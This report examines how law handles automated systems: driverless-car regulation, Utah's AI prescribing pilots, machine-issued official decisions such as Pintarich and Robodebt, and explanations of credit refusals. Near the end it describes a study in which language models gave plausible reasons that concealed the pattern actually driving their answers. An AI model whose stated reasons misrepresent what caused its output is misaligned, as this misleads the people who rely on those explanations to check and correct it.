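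A safety case could cover more of those. NHTSA's 2020 framework listed UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, as a "process" measure, separate from engineering measures of performance. It also listed compulsory disclosure as a possible tool. NHTSA could perhaps require every company to publish its safety case for outside experts to criticise, without setting a standard the argument must meet. That would be weaker than European approval, but stronger than the voluntary guidance on which NHTSA is now consulting. It may be able to require more for exempted vehicles, since the statute lets it grant exemptions on whatever terms it considers appropriate.

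Until there are performance standards, NHTSA regulates driving mainly through its power over safety defects. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) told Waymo it was investigating how the company's cars behaved around stopped school buses, including whether they could follow the relevant traffic laws. Companies' crash reports help NHTSA find such problems. Between June 2025 and July 2026, following up on these reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The defect power covers any dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that nobody thought to test, but NHTSA normally uses it only after the behaviour has occurred on a public road.

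### Britain moves the duties to companies

In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British Parliament created new legal roles and divided the driver's duties among them, rather than asking courts to treat a computer as a driver. Both steps largely followed the Law Commissions' recommendations.

Ministers may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives as long as it is in use. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. If the vehicle makes journeys with nobody in charge inside, a licensed operator must also oversee those journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

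Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a trip and will need a person in the driving seat for the rest. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". If she switches on the self-driving feature on a motorway and the car breaks the speed limit, she commits no offence, because the Act gives her immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. She must still be sober, hold a licence and make sure the car is insured. If the car prompts her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out, and she is then responsible like any other driver.

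Regulators can order the authorised company to fix the fault, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or to withhold what it must disclose, and a more serious crime if this leads to a death or serious injury. This avoids much of the trouble with punishing software, because a court can ask what people at the company knew and whether they told the truth, instead of having to decide whether a computer drove carelessly.

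The Act requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It has no equivalent of the American rule on objective tests, so officials can use expert judgement to decide whether a vehicle meets the principles. They can therefore rely on a safety case, which NHTSA could not turn into a federal standard. Manufacturers have less certainty as a result, and may not know how much evidence will be enough until officials have decided several applications.

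Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in a driving seat will have the new immunity before then. The government also planned to let companies run small taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

### When police have nobody to ticket

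The American states, which make most traffic law, need an answer sooner because driverless cars are already on their roads. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn. Nobody was inside, and California's procedure for traffic tickets required a driver to receive them.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a driverless car's company if the car appears to break a traffic law. The notice carries no fine. The company has to pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend them.

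A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company with a thousand cars, whereas losing its permit would stop the business. So it may be less unfair than it seems that a person is fined for an illegal U-turn and a company only receives a notice. Notices can also reveal a pattern. If officers issue 40 in a year and 30 of them concern the same junction, the fault is probably in the company's map or software, and one correction could fix it in every car. But notices work only if the department acts on them. If it doesn't, the company has less reason to change than a driver who risks losing her licence.

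In 2017, Texas chose a more direct solution. When judging whether a driverless car has obeyed traffic law, the state treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator, even if that owner is nowhere near the car. Police can then use much of the ordinary law on traffic offences. But each ticket covers a single offence, so Texas still needs another way to detect a fault shared by many cars.

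Police and firefighters also need to move a driverless car that is in their way. The California law requires companies to give emergency services a telephone line and a way to talk to someone through the car. Companies must also keep their cars out of an area when officials tell them to. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), members of Congress have introduced legislation that would impose similar duties nationwide, after NHTSA warned that driverless cars had interfered with emergency operations.

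### The older international rules

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since 2022 treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and traffic laws of the country where it is travelling. The amendment leaves each country to decide who takes on the driver's obligations, as Britain has done in its Act. It doesn't make the computer a driver or give it any duties.

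The UN's technical rules for vehicles need more detailed changes. The brake regulation for cars, for example, requires that the driver be able to brake from the driving seat without taking their hands off the steering control. Like the American rule about a foot control, this makes sense only if a person is in the driving seat. The UN forum that adopted the new rules on automated driving has therefore prepared companion amendments to dozens of its existing vehicle regulations.

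These amendments serve the same purpose as NHTSA's proposals on gear displays and brakes, but manufacturers in countries that use the UN system will also face a review of how the car drives, based on the safety case and its supporting tests. Without the amendments, a car with no pedals or steering wheel could pass that review and still be refused approval because of its brakes.

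## Can an AI system lawfully practise medicine?

American health law, like American road law, is split between the federal government and the states. The FDA controls which medical devices companies may sell, and the states decide who may practise medicine. A program that diagnoses or prescribes alone is a product doing a practitioner's work, so it falls under both federal and state law.

### Devices, practitioners and prescriptions

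FDA reviewers judge a device for a stated use, such as finding one eye disease in photographs of the retina. A state medical board licenses a person, who may then treat almost any disease. The board can't test her on all of them, so it relies on medical school, examinations and years of supervised work.

Prescribing is governed by both federal and state law. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and state law determines who holds such a licence. A court might read "practitioner" functionally to include an AI system, as NHTSA did with "driver", but the system would still need a licence, and states license people. The eye-screening program IDx-DR largely avoids this problem, because a clinic orders the test and a clinician decides on the treatment.

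In 2016 Congress removed some clinical software from the FDA's control. To be exempt, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program suggests a lower dose of a blood thinner and displays the patient's age, weight and kidney test beside the guideline it applied. If the weight is three years old, a doctor can notice within a minute. The program can be exempt from FDA regulation because the doctor can catch such errors. If the company connects it directly to a pharmacy, nobody reads the explanation and the exemption no longer applies, even though the program's reasoning hasn't changed.

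Executives at Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. If the experts are right, Doctronic is operating in Utah partly because the FDA has chosen not to act.

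### What Utah agreed to

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can relax a rule for one AI product for a limited time, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

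The agreement lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice if the company keeps to the terms. This promise is much less than a licence. Federal law still applies, either side can end the arrangement at any time, and the state expressly does not endorse the product.

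The division also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal while relying on the AI, provided that she does not deal directly with the patient. Once the program sends renewals without prior review, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a licensed person who has never considered it. That may help to satisfy the federal wording, but it defeats much of the purpose of requiring a licensed prescriber.

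#### How a renewal works

A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The program checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

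The pilot began with 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number as 191, probably because the state has since removed one. The list includes vitamins, contraceptives, antidepressants, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

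Critics say that renewing such drugs is not clerical work. One objection, quoted by Drug Topics (2026), is that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but the program cannot. Doctronic counters in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The comparison is reasonable for routine renewals, though a doctor who has treated someone for years may know things that the program's questions don't cover. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The state has since listed better record requirements among its improvements to the pilot.

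#### Who pays for a mistake

An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, because the agreement preserves her legal remedies. The company must also protect the two state agencies against claims arising from its work. Its malpractice insurance explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026).

It is less clear what the patient would have to prove. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors. The state later had the terms and conditions changed to clarify liability. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for AI tools that year, but none had passed one by the time of its review.

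#### The medical board objects

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

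The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Both points are relevant, but the second doesn't address what should happen once that approval stops. Carney and Tipton, the American College of Physicians' president and its governor for Utah, wrote to the board that the College opposes going further without independently validated evidence. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

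### What a few hundred cases can show

In October 2026, Utah approved a bolder pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages of review.

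| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | Every case for the first 250 patients | Two physicians approve every case for the first 100 patients |
| Review after issue | Every case for the next 1,000 patients | Every case, at least weekly, up to 500 patients |
| Sampling | 5 to 10 per cent of cases a month | 10 per cent a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

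To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These targets can catch common errors. If the program chose badly in one case in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly include at least one bad choice. The agreement target is less reliable, because a program that physicians would agree with only 93 per cent of the time in the long run still has about a three-in-ten chance of reaching 95 per cent on its first 100 cases.

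Even 500 cases are too few to show much about rare harm. If 100 patients are treated without a serious adverse event, the formula for failure-free trials supports a claim that the rate of such events is below 3 per cent. With 500 patients, that figure falls to 0.6 per cent. If the program seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing such harm among the first 500 would be only 5 per cent.

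That may be acceptable for acne creams. Doctors have used them for decades, so the pilot only has to show that the program chooses sensibly among them, not that the drugs are safe. The program's worst mistake might be to treat a skin cancer as acne, and the patient might not discover that until after the pilot had ended.

Doctronic's pilot needs more evidence because its drugs are more varied. In the first stage, a reviewer checks prescriptions for 250 patients before they are issued, but those patients are spread over about 191 drugs. If one patient in 100 takes flecainide, the first stage will include only two or three of them, and the first two stages together, with 1,250 patients, will include about a dozen. The state could allow automatic renewal drug by drug, starting with the least dangerous, instead of allowing it for the whole list at once.

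Sampling is even worse at finding a rare fault. Suppose the program handles 10,000 renewals a month and mishandles ten of them, all involving the same combination of drugs. A random 10 per cent sample would miss all ten in about one month in three, and a 5 per cent sample would miss them in about three months in five. Nolla's promise to review every side effect helps because physicians would see the cases most likely to have gone wrong, provided that patients report their side effects.

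#### The first results

The state has published results from Doctronic's first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. The first reviewer agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved.

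For every 100 requests, this leaves about two renewals that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Physicians also thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overly cautious, which is a sensible way for a new system to err.

The 97 per cent figure was calculated in a way that favours the AI. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If each physician had objected to 9 per cent of renewals at random, more than 99 per cent would still have had at least one physician's approval. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a better comparison. It reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

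Reviewers also judged the renewals from information the program had gathered. If the program failed to ask about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, two physicians could agree that a blood thinner was appropriate and both be wrong. A stronger test would have a physician interview some of the same patients without seeing the program's notes. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

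After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The disagreements between the program and the physician carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the system's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed most measurements of benefit to later stages.

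The pilot was still in its first stage in August. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had often found it overcautious. Patients would get their tablets sooner, but the tuned program would not be the one the physicians had reviewed. Before accepting the earlier results as evidence about the tuned program, the state should at least rerun the old cases and check which decisions have changed.

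### Licensing an AI as a clinician

Temporary waivers will not be enough if many companies want to use AI to practise medicine. Utah has about 40 new proposals for health pilots, and Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He wants AI systems to meet common standards of readiness before they practise, as doctors do.

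One model that Utah is considering is based on the stages of a doctor's career and would give each regulator the part it knows best. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a period of supervised work called a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules for as long as the AI was in use.

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, has drafted a different scheme for states to copy. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would treat sophisticated AI as a "provider" rather than a "device", with a state licence, a bond and insurance equivalent to a doctor's. An Iowa bill based on this model, introduced in March 2026, would license the company that operates the AI and create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to regulate it, according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026). Legislators in Idaho have introduced a similar bill.

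The Healthy Technology Act, which David Schweikert introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would settle what federal law means by a practitioner, a question these state bills leave open. An AI system could count as a practitioner only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had also approved, cleared or authorised the system.

The bill does not itself require an examination, a period of supervision or insurance. It would also accept any of the FDA's usual routes, including 510(k) clearance, which can be based on similarity to an earlier device. The first prescribing program would probably need clinical evidence, but a later one might need much less. A state that wanted stricter requirements would have to put them in its own statute.

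#### Would an examination work?

Medical examinations test a tiny part of what a doctor needs to know. They work for people because human abilities tend to go together. A candidate who can explain how two heart drugs interact can almost certainly read the label on a bottle. A program might explain the interaction perfectly and still read 0.5 milligrams as 5 when the label is creased. Examiners have never needed to test doctors on creased labels, so a pass would be little evidence that a program can read them. The exam questions may also have been in a language model's training data.

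Supporters of licensing can reply that a machine doesn't have to take the human exam. A program can be tested on 100,000 cases in a day. Examiners can also vary the photograph, the patient's wording and the order of her answers within a single case, then check whether the decision changes when it shouldn't. This would test the program more thoroughly than any exam tests a doctor. The residency would then expose the program to problems the examiners hadn't thought of, but a residency of a few hundred patients would include only the fairly common ones.

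Passing an examination once is also not enough, because a company can replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes slowly between licence renewals. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. A licence should therefore cover a particular version, with a change control plan for routine updates and a new examination for larger ones.

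#### One mistake, thousands of patients

Even a good examination will miss some faults, and every copy of the program will share them. The usual reply is that doctors share mistakes too, as when many in the United States overprescribed opioid painkillers, and that software is easier to correct. Once somebody finds the fault, the company can fix every copy and use its logs to trace the affected patients, which nobody can do with 10,000 doctors.

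This reply is persuasive about what happens after a fault is discovered. To limit the harm before then, a licence should start with a low cap on the number of patients. The system also needs more insurance than a single doctor. A common policy limit for an American doctor is $3 million a year. If one fault injured 50 patients and each had a claim worth $500,000, the total would be $25 million, and such a policy would leave most of that unpaid.

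The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, to stop doctors from protecting their own trade. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping the work, but the requirement would let a minority block a regulator that needs to act quickly on a dangerous fault. A better rule would let a simple majority suspend a program for a few months and require a supermajority only for permanent restrictions.

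In Iowa, a lobbyist for independent physicians objected to the lack of physician oversight and wanted a trained human as a safety check (Iowa Public Radio, 2026). The institute's lobbyist replied that autonomous AI could help places with too few doctors. In Utah, all but five counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. This shortage strengthens the case for a trial, but it also means fewer doctors are nearby to notice if the program goes wrong.

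### Roles reserved for people

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes new laws that limit autonomous clinical decisions and restrict AI in therapy. An earlier Illinois law, from August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Colorado's legislature passed restrictions on AI in psychotherapy in 2026, which were awaiting the governor's signature when Copic's *Legislative Landscape* (2026) appeared.

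Utah, by contrast, lets Doctronic's AI renew antidepressants and has approved a separate Legion Health pilot to renew psychiatric medicines. The difference is partly in the task. A reviewer can check a renewal against a list of conditions, but would find it much harder to define a correct reply to a grieving patient, or to notice a bad one from outside the conversation.

A ban on AI therapy is hard to apply because it is unclear where therapy begins. A company can sell a chatbot for "wellness" or "companionship", and a lonely user may tell it the same things she would tell a therapist. Regulators therefore have to judge what the product does as well as how the company describes it. The ban also prevents supervised trials that might show whether AI helps people who can't get a human therapist.

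Oregon chose a narrower rule, in force since January 2026, that bars nonhuman entities from using the title of nurse. An official can enforce it by reading an advertisement, without having to define nursing or test software. The rule protects patients from being misled into believing that a trained person is looking after them, but a company can comply by renaming its "AI nurse" a "care assistant" without changing the software.

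## Can a machine make an official decision or give reasons for one?

Statutes give official powers to named people. In Australia, the Commissioner of Taxation can cancel the interest on a late tax bill, and delegates this power to staff because one person could not handle all the requests. If a computer sends the answer and no staff member has considered the request, the letter may have no legal force, even though it looks official.

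### The letter nobody read

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, then discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's notes, they agreed that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. But Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

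Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer produced and sent the letter. He never read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office kept charging him interest and later told him it had sent the letter in error.

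Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the interest, so the office could not decide the question again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as he did, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much.

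Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the office's normal work and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, it would still have been Celantano's decision. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to stand by the payment date in the letter while disowning the part about interest. He warned that more and more decisions involve no human thought, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

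Kerr's approach is fairer to people who receive such letters, and it would still let agencies correct some mistakes. He pointed out that an agency can sometimes treat its own decision as void because of a legal error and make it again, though the tax office chose not to argue this. Kerr would require an agency to identify the legal error, while the majority would let it avoid being bound by the letter if it showed that nobody had thought about the matter.

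Pintarich was left with a bank loan, most of the interest and the office's legal costs. Late in the appeal he also argued that the letter was a contract, and that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at the trial, so another taxpayer could still try them. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. A senior tax official told senators that the office would take steps to make its automated letters reliable, but this assurance gives taxpayers no legal right.

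The software in this case only filled in a form. The majority's test would cause more trouble if a program refused benefits by itself, because nobody would have gone through a mental process. A claimant might then struggle to show that there was a decision to appeal against. The majority accepted that its test may not suit every issue, so it's uncertain how widely the ruling applies.

### Treating the computer's output as an official's decision

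Legislators can close this gap with a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Australia's social security law has had one since 2001. It lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) counts 46 instances of Australian legislation that authorise automated decisions.

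According to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, a program can make a decision under a statute only if that statute expressly authorises it to. The statute should also name somebody with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency. Similarly, in Britain, the *Use of computers* section of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions about welfare benefits if an officer is responsible for its operation.

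If a program rejects a pension claim, a deeming provision gives the claimant a dated decision that she can appeal against and an official who is responsible for it. The official can't disown the decision on the ground that no person took part in it. A deeming provision would probably not have helped Pintarich, though, because nobody had arranged for the letter program to decide anything.

Critics object that deeming provisions create decisions nobody has considered. One reply is that the law already attributes decisions to people who didn't make them. *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, a speech by the Australian federal judge Perry, cites the argument that naming a minister as the decision-maker keeps a decision open to political accountability, even though a member of staff nearly always makes it. In that case, however, the member of staff has read the file, so someone has considered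 the decision.

The objection has little force when the law requires only a calculation, such as a pension rate based on age and income, but much more when the law calls for judgement. For example, the tax office may cancel interest if "special circumstances" make this fair and reasonable. A programmer can list floods and stays in hospital as special circumstances, but may not think of a taxpayer whose bookkeeper hid the tax office's letters for two years. The program would then refuse that taxpayer, and a deeming provision would make the refusal official without giving anyone a chance to notice that the list was too short. OPC tells agencies to seek legal advice before they automate decisions that involve discretion, and parliamentary committees check whether a program would apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual attention.

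A deeming provision also can't make a wrong calculation lawful. Australia's social security law had contained its deeming provision for well over a decade by the time of the Robodebt scheme, which estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. The scheme then demanded some of those benefits back.

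#### Where the Australian reform stands

In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear ways to seek review and rules that independent experts could inspect. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it was still promising to develop the framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

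Independent MP Kate Chaney announced her own bill in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) and introduced it on 7 September. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally bar programs from making discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, and would give people a meaningful explanation of automated decisions that affect them. The bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

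From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by Australia's privacy law to disclose in their privacy policies how they use automated decisions, as Corrs' *Automated decision-making* explains. A citizen will be able to find out that an agency uses a program, but not the reasons for a decision against her.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she fell short of the lender's minimum score isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

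Four reasons may explain very little of a modern model's score. Suppose a lender requires 600 points, and its model gives an applicant 570, where a typical successful applicant gets 650. The 80-point gap comes from 200 small differences between the two applicants, and the four largest account for only 12 points in total. The lender can truthfully list those four as its reasons. But if the applicant corrected all four, she would score 582 and the lender would still refuse her.

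To find the largest differences, lenders can use an attribution method, which divides a score among the model's inputs. A common one uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. The software starts with a reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, recording how each swap changes the score. The result can depend on the order of the swaps, so the method averages over all possible orders, or a sample if there are too many.

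Now suppose two lenders use much simpler models, with only two inputs. Both require 600 points.

| Applicant | First lender's score | Second lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Long in job, long at address | 650 | 650 |
| New job only | 650 | 570 |
| New address only | 650 | 570 |
| New job and new address | 570 | 570 |

The applicant has just moved to another city for work, so both lenders refuse her. The first lender deducts 80 points only if both her job and her address are new. The second deducts 80 points if either is new, and no more if both are. When the two changes are entered one at a time, the whole deduction comes with the later change at the first lender and with the earlier change at the second. Averaged over both orders, each change accounts for 40 points at both lenders.

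Both lenders can therefore send her the same notice, giving "length of employment" and "length of residence" as the reasons. Yet the first lender would have approved her if either had been longer, while the second would have required both to be longer. The attributions are arithmetically correct, but she can't tell from them what would have changed the result. A lender could explain in a short letter how two inputs combine, but not how 40 do.

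The choice of reference applicant can also change which reason comes first. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare an applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Say an applicant earns 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who just passed average 25 for income and 50 for credit history, while all applicants average 45 for each. She is furthest below the first group on credit history, but furthest below the second on income. The lender could lawfully list either reason first.

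#### The withdrawn guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two documents on how these duties apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it rejected the excuse that a model was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). It also warned that attribution methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

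The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) not to pick a reason from its sample checklist if the real reason was something else. If a model marked an applicant down for her profession, for example, "insufficient income" would probably not be acceptable. The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty.

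The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The commentary still requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to credit, and gives the age of a car as an example. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the duty applies to AI, and may have made lenders less afraid of enforcement.

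The bureau may have issued a new explanation since. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that Circular 2026-03 appeared in May 2026 with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. Liput may have confused the two because their numbers and content are so similar, so a lender should check with the bureau before relying on the newer one.

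### Europe's limits on automated decisions

European law restricts when a decision can be automated, as well as requiring an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

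The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

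The ruling depends on who decides in practice, regardless of who signs the letter. An English court took a similar approach to officials who deduct money from benefits to pay landlords. GCN Chambers' *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* reports that the officials could in theory override their program but in reality would follow it. The ruling's phrase "draws strongly" is vague. A lender that follows the score in 99 per cent of cases surely meets the test, but the Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a lender that follows it in 70 per cent does.

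In February 2025 the Court ruled on explanations in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the credit agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

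That suggestion would help the applicant with the new job and the new address. The first lender would tell her that more time in her job would have been enough, and the second would tell her that it would not have been. But if a model has 300 inputs, there may be thousands of changes that would reverse the decision, and the company chooses which to mention. It could pick one that she can't make, such as having opened her first bank account ten years earlier.

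Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An employer that offers these safeguards could therefore let a program reject job applicants. Most of the protection now comes after the decision, and rejected applicants need the time and confidence to use it.

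### Are human reasons any better?

People's explanations of their own decisions can mislead, just as explanations of a machine's decisions can. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, which 40 per cent chose, over the pair on the far left, which only 12 per cent chose. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

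Language models can make a similar mistake. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons for it, without mentioning the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that fluent reasons are poor evidence of what caused an answer, whether a person or a model gives them.

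It is only partly true that the law holds machines to a standard that humans don't meet, as some people conclude, because official reasons do more than report what someone was thinking. They also let people check the decision. Suppose an official refuses a permit for a food stall because the pavement is less than two metres wide. The applicant can measure the pavement. If the official approves a stall on a narrower pavement the next week, the applicant can ask why. Both checks work even if the official's real motive was that she dislikes the smell of the food.

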